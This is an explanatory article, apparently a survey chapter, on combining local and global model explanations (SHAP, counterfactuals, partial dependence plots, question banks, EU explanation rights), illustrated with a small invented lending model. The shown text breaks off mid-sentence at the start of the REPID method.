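# Combining local and global explanations of a model to answer a stakeholder's question

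## Local and global explanations of a model's decisions

A local explanation of a machine-learning model accounts for one decision, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves across many cases. People want both in lending, for example. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a model fitted to past loans. A regulator asks the bank whether the model is fair, and a rejected applicant asks why she was turned down.

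A bank could tell a rejected loan applicant which details of her application lowered her score, or how much more she would have had to earn to get the loan. That would answer her question, but it would do little for a regulator, because one application cannot show whether the bank turns down one group of people more readily than another. For the regulator, the bank might chart the average score at each level of income over a hundred thousand applications. The chart would not help the applicant much, because it would not show what counted against her, and the average might not fit a person like her.

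In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed, as a hypothesis for others to test, that knowledge of general patterns may matter most to someone looking for bias or scientific understanding, and reasons for a specific decision to someone who must justify it. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the same distinction for finance in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper. They say that developers, validators and regulators care more about a model's overall behaviour, while individual customers care more about their own case.

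The matching is a fair first approximation, but it fails as soon as either party asks a second question. A regulator who finds that approvals differ between groups will want to know which applications account for the difference, and what in those applications caused it. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs to know how the bank treated comparable people, because she cannot make her case from her own file.

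Some experimental evidence suggests that the kind of explanation affects which unfairness people notice. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) recruited 160 people online and showed each one six criminal defendants, with a model's prediction of whether the defendant would reoffend and an explanation in one of four styles. Some participants saw a description of the whole model, either the weight of each feature or the outcomes of past defendants in each category. Others saw an explanation specific to the defendant, either the changes that would have flipped the prediction or the outcomes of similar past defendants. For some defendants, a change of race alone flipped the prediction. Participants rated those predictions less fair than the rest, and the gap was wider when the explanation concerned the single case. The result is not strong, because the overall effect of style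 on that gap fell short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07), and showing the changes that would flip a prediction markedly lowered ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race.

### Models, predictions and post-hoc explanations

A *model* here is a function that a program has fitted to past data. It takes the *features* of a case (recorded facts such as income or debt) and returns a *prediction*, such as a score or a probability of default. The lender then uses a rule, usually a cut-off, to turn the prediction into a decision. This step matters because some methods explain the prediction and others explain the decision, and two applicants whose scores differ by one point can get different decisions.

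A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's behaviour produced after the model has been trained. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) contrasts such explanations with transparency, meaning an understanding of the mechanism by which a model works. He compares them to the reasons people give for their own choices, which can be useful even though they reveal little about what went on in the brain. In *Succinct Interaction-Aware Explanations*, Xu, Cüppers and Vreeken (2024) describe the usual method, which is to perturb the model's input and analyse its output. Because this method treats the model as a black box, it works on any type of model.

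Post-hoc explanations are convenient, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that they may not match what the model computes, that a slight change in the input can produce a very different explanation, and that the field has no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct.

A *local explanation* explains the model's output for one case. A *global explanation* describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset or population. Some writers use "global" more strictly, for an explanation from which the local ones can be derived. The book *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a standard epidemic model, which consists of a few differential equations with fixed rates at which people move from one state to the next. Anyone who has the equations can work out what happens in any particular outbreak. According to the book, such an explanation is often impossible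 to give for a complex model. Post-hoc methods instead provide a summary, which isn't enough to derive the local explanations. For example, a curve of average scores doesn't show why the model rejected a particular case.

Most work that combines local and global explanations uses a few types of output. Among the local ones, a *SHAP value* is the part of the difference between one prediction and the average prediction that the method attributes to one feature. A *counterfactual explanation* is a small change to one case's inputs that would change the model's decision. Among the global ones, a *partial dependence plot*, or PDP, is a curve of the model's average output as one feature is set to each of its values in turn. A *global attribution* ranks the features by how strongly they affect the model's predictions over a whole dataset.

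Customers could receive local explanations in plain language. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give a SHAP-style example in which an insurer tells a driver that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium and vehicle type a 30% impact. In their counterfactual example, a bank tells an applicant that it would have approved the mortgage if the applicant's average debt had been 15% lower. They think a counterfactual message may suit laypeople better than a technical explanation.

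### A small lending model

The model below is an invention, small enough for a reader to check any explanation of it by hand. It has three features, with income and debt in arbitrary units:

score = 12 × income − debt + 2 × years at address

The lender approves every application that scores 40 or more. Eight people apply, four from group A and four from group B. The groups represent the two values of a *protected attribute*, a characteristic such as sex or age for which law or custom restricts unequal treatment.

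| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years at address | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | approve |
| A2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 27 | reject |
| A3 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 54 | approve |
| A4 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 44 | approve |
| B1 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 33 | reject |
| B2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 21 | reject |
| B3 | 4 | 10 | 2 | 42 | approve |
| B4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 32 | reject |

Each applicant in group A has the same income and debt as the applicant with the same number in group B, and the two differ only in their years at the address. The formula has no term for group membership. The lender still approves three applicants from group A and one from group B.

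If B1 asks why the loan was denied, a list of the features behind B1's score can't mention the group, because the formula does not contain it. B1's file also doesn't show that A1, with the same income and debt, got a loan. The regulator has the whole table and can see the gap between the groups, but can't tell from approval counts what caused it. A careful reader can find the cause by eye in a table with eight rows and three features, but the regulator needs tools when there are fifty features and the model is too complex to write on one line.

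This small model is transparent in the strict sense that Lipton discusses, because a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Some real credit models are fairly similar. The American credit-scoring company FICO stated in a 2011 technical report cited by Lipton that it trained its models with logistic regression, which also adds up weighted features, and gave interpretability as a reason. A deep neural network may instead pass the same inputs through several layers and thousands of interacting parameters.

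Even a formula as plain as this one does not explain a decision by itself. *Are Linear Regression Models White Box and Interpretable?* (2024) gives the example of a rejected mortgage. Each coefficient in a linear model is the same for every applicant, and it does not show a client what made their application weak. The paper concludes that linear regression is not a white box at the level of the single case. That seems too strong, because anyone who has the coefficients and the applicant's details can recompute the score exactly. But whether B1's income helped or hurt depends on whose income the lender compares it with, which the formula does not specify.

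### Where the distinction comes from

The distinction between local and global explanations goes back to research on expert systems, programs that applied rules engineers had drawn from human specialists. Explanations from early systems largely restated the rules, but a few systems went further. Users of the medical system MYCIN could ask why it had not reached some other conclusion, according to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for DARPA, the US defence research agency.

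Wick and Thompson (1992) argued in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* that a trace of a program's steps suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. They proposed treating explanation as its own problem, with a separate process that reorganised the line of reasoning and added knowledge of the subject to support the result. Dodge and colleagues, who credit them with the division into global and local explanations, say that people who are still learning a system may need a global explanation of how it works, while people who use it for real work tend to rely on local explanations of particular results.

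Research on explanation then declined along with expert systems. The DARPA review places this "Explainability Winter" between the early 1990s and the early 2010s. The partial dependence plot, one of the main global tools, came out of statistics in the middle of that period. Xu and colleagues trace it to Friedman's (2001) *Greedy function approximation*, which presented gradient boosting, a method that builds a predictor out of many small decision trees, together with tools for interpreting the result. A predictor made of hundreds of trees has no coefficients to read, but the plot shows how its output changes with one input, which is part of what a linear formula would show. Xu and colleagues add that a single global summary can be inconclusive when many features interact.

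In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) showed that six existing methods for explaining a prediction were variants of one scheme, which gives each feature a share of the credit. They proved that only one way of dividing the credit satisfies three conditions they considered desirable, and they named the resulting values SHAP. These explanations are local because each one covers the prediction for a single input.

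Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, started from a legal debate over whether the European Union's new data protection regulation gave people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They argued that it created no legally binding right, but that companies should provide explanations anyway and could do so without disclosing how their algorithms work. In their example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Such an explanation should help the person understand the decision, find grounds to contest it, and learn what to change next time. These are all aims of the person affected by the decision, and none of them is to get an overview of how the model treats everyone else.

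Each tool thus answered one sort of question, and most later tools also give one kind of explanation. *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* (Du, Liu and Hu, 2018) could therefore sort the field into separate lines of research on post-hoc global explanation, post-hoc local explanation, and models that are interpretable by design. The DARPA review warned a year later that explaining one decision gives different information from explaining how the system works in general, and suggested that the general explanation may help people understand the particular ones.

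An early exception is the credit model that Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021) built in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*. Its score breaks down into subscales, and it comes with an interactive display of the whole model and several explanations for any single decision. A loan officer can look up similar past cases, see the features that mattered most, or read a short summary of the decision, and all of these agree with the global model. The work won a recognition award from FICO in the first public challenge on explainable machine learning. However, the explanations agree because of how the model is designed, so a bank that already uses a different model would have to replace it to get the same benefit. A bank that keeps its model has to produce global and local explanations with post-hoc techniques, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out are not mutually exclusive.

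## Turning a stakeholder's question into a sequence of explanations

A bank that can produce both local and global explanations still has to decide which to produce first and what to show next. A common approach is to start from the stakeholder's question, because it rules out most of the methods.

### Questions and the explanations that answer them

In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) drew up a list of such questions. They began with the questions that explanation methods of the time could answer, then discussed this list with 20 designers and user researchers at IBM, who recalled what users of their products wanted to know. Of the 170 user questions collected, 124 fitted the list's categories. The team set aside 22 of the others as too specific to one product and condensed the remaining 24 into five new questions. The finished list, the XAI (explainable AI) Question Bank,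 has more than 50 questions in nine categories.

*Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (Liao, Pribić and colleagues, 2021) then matched each category to explanations that software libraries already offered. The table below follows its guide, with the questions rewritten for the lending example.

| Category | Question in the lending example | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
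| How | How does the model score applications in general? | A global attribution, a partial dependence plot, or a simpler model that imitates the original |
| Why | Why did B1 score 33? | SHAP values for B1, or similar applicants with the same outcome |
| Why not | Why did B1 not get the loan? | The features that stood in the way, or typical approved applicants |
| How to be that | What would have to change for B1 to get the loan? | A counterfactual explanation |
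| How to still be this | How much more debt could A1 have and keep the loan? | The range of values that leaves the decision as it is |
| What if | What would B1 score with an income of 4? | The model's new output, or a curve of outputs as income varies |
| Performance | How often does the model misjudge applicants? | Error rates and measures of uncertainty |
| Data | Whose past loans did the developers use? | Documentation of the training data |
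| Output | What may the lender use the score for? | Documentation of the model's scope |

With a model this small, a reader can answer several of the questions by hand. B1 would score 45 and get the loan with an income of 4. An income of about 3.6 would also be enough, and so would another three and a half years at the address. Paying off the whole debt would not be enough, because it would raise the score only to 38. A1 would keep the loan with a debt of up to 8.

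Post-hoc explanations cover only the first six categories. For the last three, the lender has to measure the model's errors or document how its developers built it.

A question's category determines the level and form of the answer more than it determines the algorithm. The guide puts the partial dependence plot under both "how" and "what if". The plot averages over everyone, so it answers "what if" only for the population. An applicant who asks about her own income needs the *individual curve*, which shows the model's output for one case as one feature changes. SHAP can also serve two categories. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under European data protection law, a SHAP summary of the whole model answered "how" and the SHAP values of a single case answered "why".

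*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) gives an example of a poorly matched explanation, in which a bank sends a rejected applicant a SHAP list of the 100 most important features when a counterfactual would have shown that $200 more income was enough. The right kind of explanation can also mislead. In another of the paper's examples, a bank tells a woman that she needed a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but deliberately omits that the model would have approved her had she been a man. Both counterfactuals are true, so the answer a person gets to a "how to be that" question depends on who chooses it.

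People ask some of the nine kinds of question more often than others. The designers in *Questioning the AI* often ranked "why" and "why not" at the top and repeatedly put performance at the bottom. They recalled only three user questions of the "what if" and "how to be" kinds, perhaps because few products offered such answers. They also found that users often ask "why" after a surprise, when they are implicitly asking "why not" as well. One designer worked on a tool that predicted clothing sales and explained its predictions with LIME, which, like SHAP, gives each feature some of the credit for a prediction. LIME could show that a pair of trousers would not sell because it was boot cut, but not whether a skinny cut would have sold. When B1 asks why the lender said no, the reply should therefore probably include a counterfactual as well as a list of features.

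The bank has limitations. Liao and colleagues acknowledged that they had heard only from designers at one company, not from users. In *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) watched 12 art historians think aloud while using an image-search system, and sorted their remarks by the bank's questions. They judged the bank useful, but they had to add 11 questions and found some of the existing ones hard to tell apart. For example, the same remark often fitted both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?"

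The gap is larger for lending, because no category covers comparisons between groups of people. Later lists partly fill this gap. For example, *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) includes the question of how feature importance changes across subgroups.

### Who asks which question

Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, describe five groups with different aims: developers, business owners, people who make decisions with a model's help, people affected by those decisions, and regulators. For lending, three groups are enough: operators (the first three combined), people affected by the decisions, and regulators.

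Affected people want a different outcome or grounds to contest the one they got, so they mostly ask "why not" and "how to be that". Operators' questions depend on their job. A developer looking for faults wants to know how the model works and where it fails, while a loan officer wants the reasons for the model's output on the application they are reviewing. Regulators check for compliance, so they start by asking how the model works, about its data, and how well it performs overall and for each group.

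These are only tendencies, because one person may need several kinds of answer. In a hospital project, Liao and colleagues collected 54 questions from nine doctors and research nurses about a planned model of patients' risk. One participant asked 12 of them, moving from a single case to the whole model in one interview. She first asked why a patient was at risk, then what she could change in the patient's care. When the interviewers asked what would make her comfortable with the system, she asked about the choice of algorithm and the people in the training data.

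Different groups can also want the same kind of explanation. Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, studied a carmaker's model for goodwill requests, in which dealers ask the maker to help pay for repairs that the warranty does not cover. Business specialists, request assessors and IT experts all reported that short texts based on local feature importance significantly increased their trust. The result covers only the operators' side, and greater trust does not necessarily mean better decisions. A car owner whose request failed might have preferred to know what would have changed the answer.

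If a company uses a separate method to answer each group of stakeholders, the answers may describe the model in incompatible ways. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, illustrate this with a model that predicts whether farmed abalone are old enough to harvest. Developers ask which measurements matter, farm staff ask why one batch is not ready, auditors ask whether the model treats subpopulations consistently, and wholesalers want the price justified. Müller and colleagues therefore want a company to keep one lasting record of the model's behaviour and draw every explanation from it.

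### Rules for what may come next

Question lists pair each question with one answer. In *The Grammar of Interactive Explanatory Model Analysis*, Baniecki, Parzych and Biecek (2020) observed that every explanation raises new questions. They therefore treated the analysis of a model as a sequence of explanations and set out which ones may follow one another.

They sort explanations along two dimensions. The first is the object of the explanation, which can be the data, the model or one *instance* (a single case). The second is the kind of analysis. An analysis of *parts* shows how much each feature contributes, a *profile* shows how the output changes as one feature changes, and a *distribution* shows which values are common. Their rules use seven of the nine combinations.

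| | Parts | Profile | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | SHAP values for one case | Individual curve | (none) |
| Model | Global SHAP importance | Partial dependence plot | (none) |
| Data | Correlations between features | Scatter plot | Histogram |

The rules take the form of a context-free grammar, the device linguists and computer scientists use to define which sentences are well formed in a language. Here the words are explanations and a sentence is a sequence of them. The main rules are these:

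- After the parts of an instance, a person may look at that instance's profile for a feature of their choice, or at the parts of the whole model.
- After an instance's profile, the next step is the distribution of that feature in the data, or the model's profile for the same feature.
- After the parts of the model, the next step is a model profile for some feature, or the parts of the data.
- After a model's profile, the next step is the profile or the distribution of the data.

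A person may stop at any point, or return to an earlier explanation and take another branch. Baniecki and colleagues built the approach into a dashboard, modelStudio, and tested it with 30 data scientists.

The demonstration is on a model that estimates footballers' market value using data from the video game FIFA 20. The model valued Cristiano Ronaldo at €38 million, and the analysis took six steps.

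1. *Which features matter most for this valuation?* SHAP values showed that Ronaldo's reactions and ball control raised it most. Age was the only feature that lowered it.
2. *What would the model estimate if he were younger or older?* On his individual curve for age, the highest valuation was more than three times the lowest.
3. *How many players are his age?* A histogram showed that the vast majority were younger. The model had few similar players to learn from, so its estimate for him might be poor.
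4. *Is the effect of age typical?* The partial dependence plot showed the same pattern for players in general, with value falling about fivefold with age if skills stayed the same.
5. *How are age and value related in the original data?* The analysts asked because younger players probably have weaker skills, which the plot in step 4 ignores. They charted the average recorded value at each age for comparison.
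6. *Which features matter most for all players?* Permutation importance, which measures how much worse the predictions become after someone shuffles one feature's values among the players, picked out reactions, age and ball control.

Most steps resolve a doubt raised by the previous answer. Age stands out in the first step, so the second draws its curve, which can be trusted only if the data contain enough players of Ronaldo's age. By the fourth step, the question is no longer about Ronaldo. The last step returns to an option that the analysts could have pursued after the first.

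Starting from a single case gives the analyst a reason for each global question, but the questions then depend on which case the analyst chose. An analyst of the lending model who started with A3 and B3 would find two people with the same income and debt who both got loans, and might never look at years at address.

An analyst who starts from the whole model avoids that risk but may not know which case to examine, because an average doesn't identify one. Once a sequence starts with the whole model, the grammar allows only moves to another view of the model or to the data, so an analyst who wants to look at B1 has to start a new sequence. A regulator usually starts from the whole model, and so needs another way to choose a case.

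### Letting a hypothesis choose the next question

The grammar also does not specify which permitted move to make. One way to choose is to start with a hypothesis and look for evidence that would support or undermine it. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Tim Miller (2023) argues that decision-support tools should work this way. He compares a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to do and then defends the advice, with one called Prudence, who asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it.

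Miller argues that most explainable AI recommends a decision and then justifies it. People tend either to ignore the recommendation or to follow it even when it is wrong, and the explanation often makes little difference because many do not engage with it. He proposes instead that the person suggest a hypothesis and the tool provide evidence for and against that hypothesis or any other. In his example, a tool for diagnosing skin lesions narrows seven possible conditions to three and, for whichever one the doctor picks, lists the signs that fit and the signs that do not.

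B1 could use the same approach. If she suspects that her debt is why she was denied the loan, she can ask what her score would be with no debt. It would be 38, which is still a rejection, so debt cannot be the only obstacle. She might next suspect her income or her time at the address.

Miller supports the idea with a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph (2003). Those who fixed on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about all of them did not do much better. Those who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. Miller concedes that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting advice.

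Some experimental evidence supports this. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people who received evidence for and against hypotheses made more accurate decisions, and relied on the system less, than people who received a recommendation or only an explanation of the AI's output. However, they were slightly more likely than people who received a recommendation to disregard correct help (under-reliance).

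Miller intends the approach for medium- or high-stakes decisions, where someone accountable has time to think, and he accepts that recommendations may suit decisions made at scale. The approach is therefore a poor fit for a lender that scores thousands of applications a day. He treats regulation as a separate use of explainable AI, but extending his method to audits seems natural because an auditor has time to think and usually has a suspicion to test.

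### Two paths through the lending example

A regulator who looks at the eight applications might ask:

1. Does the lender approve group A more often than group B?
2. Which features does the model rely on most?
3. Do the groups differ on any of those features?
4. Which applicants have the same income and debt but got different decisions?
5. Why did A1 get a loan when B1 did not?
6. What would B1 have scored with A1's years at the address?
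7. Does the same change matter for the other pairs?
8. How much of the gap between the groups would remain if the lender ignored time at address?
9. Does time at address predict repayment well enough to justify using it?

B1 might ask:

1. Why did the lender reject me?
2. Which of my details counted against me, and by how much?
3. What is the smallest change that would have got me the loan?
4. Could I make that change, and how long would it take?
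5. Did anyone with my income and debt get a loan?
6. What was different about that person?
7. Does that difference count against people in my group more often than against others?
8. Is the lender allowed to use it?

The regulator starts with a group difference, then examines one pair of applicants, and finally checks whether that pair is typical. Like the analysts of the football model, B1 starts with a single case and moves to more general explanations, but from her fifth question on she needs other people's records.

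### What European law entitles an affected person to ask

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court has interpreted that right more broadly than Wachter and colleagues did in 2017.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), C-203/22, a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too weak. The company told her that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. An Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how her score had come about. A second Austrian court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court of Justice what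 the company had to hand over.

According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It may be appropriate to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Sending her the algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible.

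The judgment gives B1 an answer to the question bank's "why" question and probably to its "what if" question, but it does not let her see directly how the lender treated other people. If the lender thinks an answer contains other people's protected data or trade secrets, it must submit the material to a data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. Her fifth, sixth and seventh questions may therefore have to go through an official. Data protection authorities are better placed than she is, since the GDPR lets them demand all the personal data and other information they need for their work.

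Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right, which lets a person significantly affected by a decision ask the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The trade body Leaseurope notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

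The starting date of Article 86 is unclear. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the rules for this class of high-risk system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. However, the delay covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. On its wording, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which defines them, is in the delayed part. Until December 2027, a lender could argue that the right does not yet cover any system.

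### Where a sequence ends

The grammar lets a sequence stop after any explanation, so it doesn't determine when one should stop. A better test is whether the person can now decide what to do. A designer in *Questioning the AI* described a tool that warned of late deliveries. Its users wanted to know why a delivery would be late because the reason determined their next step. They could do nothing about the weather, but a smaller problem might need only a phone call.

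By that test, B1 could stop after the third and fourth questions if she only wants a loan and can raise her income to 3.6. If she suspects discrimination, she can't tell from the same answer whether it occurred, so she has to keep asking.

Other sequences end when an explanation cannot answer the next question. The art historians whom Sipos and colleagues observed often asked who was responsible for the system, and they needed a name. The regulator's ninth question is also of this kind. Explanations can show how heavily the model relies on time at address and whom that affects. But the regulator needs the lender's loan records to check whether the feature predicts repayment, and the law determines whether prediction is a good enough reason to use it. A regulator who gets that far should ask for the repayment records rather than another chart of the model's behaviour.

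## How explanations of single cases add up to a view of the whole model

In the lending example, the regulator moves between the whole model and single applicants, which only works if the numbers at the two levels are connected. The two most common global tools provide this connection by averaging over single cases. Global SHAP importance averages absolute SHAP values, and a partial dependence plot averages individual curves. Both averages can mislead, and the usual remedy is to examine the individual cases behind them.

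### From one prediction to its SHAP values

SHAP values come from a game theory method that Shapley (1953) devised to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between one prediction and the average prediction.

The method needs a score for a case when only some of its features are known. The usual approach keeps the known features at the applicant's values, fills in the others from each case in the reference sample, and averages the resulting scores. This average is v(S), where S is the set of known features. With nothing known about B1, v is 37, the average score of the eight applicants. If only her one year at the address is known, each of the eight is scored with their own income and debt but one year at the address, and the average falls to 32.

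The effect of a feature may depend on which others are already known, so the formula averages over every order in which someone could reveal them. For feature j out of p features:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! × (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S plus j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before j. With three features, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one feature, and 1/3 when S has both of the others.

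Adding B1's years at address lowers the score from 37 to 32 if nothing else is known or if only her income is known, and from 38 to 33 if her debt is known, with or without her income. The change is always −5, so the SHAP value is −5.

The four differences agree because the model simply adds up its features. For any linear model, the formula therefore reduces to a shortcut:

SHAP value = weight × (the applicant's value − the average value)

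B1's years at address get a value of 2 × (1 − 3.5) = −5. Her income is exactly average, so it gets 0, and her debt is one unit below average, so it gets +1.

The three values add up to −4, which is her score of 33 minus the average of 37. This holds for every model, because the differences along any ordering of the features add up to the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction. A different reference sample, with a different average, would give different SHAP values.

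| Applicant | Income | Debt | Years at address | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0 | +1 | +5 | +6 | 43 |
| A2 | −12 | +1 | +1 | −10 | 27 |
| A3 | +12 | −4 | +9 | +17 | 54 |
| A4 | 0 | +2 | +5 | +7 | 44 |
| B1 | 0 | +1 | −5 | −4 | 33 |
| B2 | −12 | +1 | −5 | −16 | 21 |
| B3 | +12 | −4 | −3 | +5 | 42 |
| B4 | 0 | +2 | −7 | −5 | 32 |
| **Average size** | **6** | **2** | **5** | | |

Each row is a local explanation. The last line is the global SHAP importance, the average of each column after dropping the minus signs. Income ranks first at 6, followed by years at address at 5 and debt at 2.

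That ranking is correct, but it doesn't show that income contributed nothing to four of the eight scores, including B1's, or that years at address mattered most for those four applicants. Dropping the signs also hides that years at address raised every score in group A and lowered every score in group B.

### Rankings depend on the summary

An average is one way to summarise a column of SHAP values. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) compared four in *Summarize with Caution*. They had interviewed ten machine-learning developers and found that all of them used rankings based on the average size of the values, though some knew the weaknesses of this method. They then trained one model on the Adult dataset, from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year, and another on NHANES, a long-running health study, to predict the risk of death.

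Besides the average size, they ranked features by three other summaries:

- the *range*, from the lowest SHAP value to the highest
- the *typical range*, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
- the share of people for whom the feature was among the three most influential

In the Adult model, capital loss ranked eighth by the average size of its contribution to predictions but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain ranked third by average size but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Hours worked per week had a much lower average (0.43 against 0.73 for capital gain) but was in the top three for 34%. In the NHANES model, red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range. A few outliers probably caused the red cell count's large range.

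In the lending example, the ranges are 24 for income, 16 for years at address and 6 for debt, which is the same order as the averages. But income and years at address tie when features are ranked by the number of applicants for whom they are the largest influence, with four each.

Seven of the ten developers then worked through one of the models, first with the standard ranking and then with all four. Five looked for features whose rank changed, either to learn about the model or to start debugging it. One found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably meant that the values were missing or entered wrongly. As Okeson and colleagues had hoped, the extra rankings made the developers less sure that they understood the model, but the developers worried about the time it would take to compare the rankings. The study was small and had no comparison group, so it shows how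 developers might use several rankings, but not that they reach better conclusions by doing so.

Developers also use the average to decide which features to drop. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, showed that a feature can have a global SHAP importance of exactly 0 even though the model uses it. In their two-feature example, all the data lie on a ring when one feature is plotted against the other. When SHAP fills in unknown features, it combines one case's value with another's, and many of these combinations lie off the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the model's outputs at those points so that one feature's SHAP value was zero everywhere on the ring, although the outputs on the ring varied with that feature.

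Bhattacharjee and colleagues' remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing SHAP values, so that the averages also cover combinations that never occurred. In the lending data, shuffling could produce an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 10, which none of the eight applicants has. They proved that a feature with a small importance on the shuffled data has little effect on the model's output, even if the analyst computes the values with KernelSHAP, the most popular approximation. They built the ring example on purpose, so ordinary models may rarely behave that way. The problem matters more in an audit, because a lender with something to hide could also build such a model.

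### Individual curves and the partial dependence plot

B1's individual curve for years at address keeps her income at 3 and her debt at 5:

12 × 3 − 5 + 2 × years = 31 + 2 × years

The partial dependence plot is the average of these curves over all n cases. At each value z of the feature, it is:

PDP(z) = (1/n) × Σ f(z, the other features of case i)

The curves of the eight applicants start at 31, 19, 38 and 32, with two applicants on each, and they all rise by 2 points a year. The PDP is the average of these curves, 30 + 2 × years.

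A1 and B1 differ only in their years at address, so they share one curve. The curve shows why their outcomes differ and what B1 would score after a longer stay.

The PDP is also linked to the SHAP values. At one year, it has a height of 32, which is the v used in the SHAP calculation when only B1's years at address were known. Subtracting the average score of 37 gives her SHAP value of −5 for that feature. In a model that only adds up its features, anyone with the PDPs and the average score can therefore work out every applicant's SHAP values, so the global explanation keeps all the information in them.

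### What averaging hides

That breaks down when features *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another. A simple example is a model that multiplies two features, f = x₁ × x₂, where each is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability.

If an analyst sets x₁ to +1 for everyone, half of the cases have x₂ = +1 and an output of 1, and the other half have an output of −1. The average is 0, and it is also 0 when x₁ is set to −1, so the PDP is flat. A flat PDP usually means that a feature has no effect, but here changing the sign of x₁ changes the sign of every output. The individual curves show this, since half rise from −1 to 1 and half fall from 1 to −1.

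Knowing either feature alone leaves the expected output at 0, and knowing both gives x₁ × x₂, so each feature's SHAP value is half of that product. This is +1/2 when the output is 1 and −1/2 when it is −1. Each feature therefore has a global SHAP importance of 1/2.

The importance shows that x₁ matters, but not how. The additive model f = x₁/2 + x₂/2 gives both features the same importance of 1/2. An analyst who also has the PDP could tell the two models apart, because its line rises in the additive model and stays flat in the other. If a feature has a flat PDP and a positive importance, its effect must depend on other features, but neither summary shows which ones or in which direction.

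The analyst needs more than one case for that. When both features are +1, each has a SHAP value of 1/2 under either model. When x₁ is still +1 but x₂ is −1, x₁ gets +1/2 again in the additive model but −1/2 in the multiplying model. An additive model always gives the same value of a feature the same credit, so the change of sign shows that x₁ interacts with x₂, the only feature that differs between the two cases.

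Features interact in the lending decision, though not in the lending score, because the effect of each feature on the decision depends on how close the others bring the applicant to the cut-off at 40. A1 and B1 need 4.5 years at their address to get a loan. The applicants numbered 4 need four years, those numbered 3 need only one, and those numbered 2 would need 10.5, longer than anyone in the data has stayed.

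If the bank charted the approval rate against years at address, the line would rise from 25% at one year to 50% at four years and 75% at four and a half. B1's decision would stay the same for the next three years and change half a year later, but from the chart she might conclude that each extra year improves her chances a little. B2 would not be approved even with A3's eight years at address.

### Keeping the cases in view

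One fix is to draw the individual curves behind the PDP, so readers can see whether the average describes them. The equivalent for SHAP is the *dependence plot*, a scatter plot with one dot per case, the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. In the lending example, the dots for years at address fall on a straight line, while in the multiplying model the dots at x₁ = +1 are at two different heights.

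These plots show that something interacts with the feature, but not what. Analysts often colour the dots by a second feature to look for a pattern. According to *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023), a clear pattern becomes hard to find when the interactions are complex. A chart with a hundred thousand curves would probably also be unreadable.

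*Regional effects* are a compromise between one average and all the cases. The analyst splits the data into groups whose curves have similar shapes and draws a separate PDP for each. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, do this with a decision tree, in four steps:

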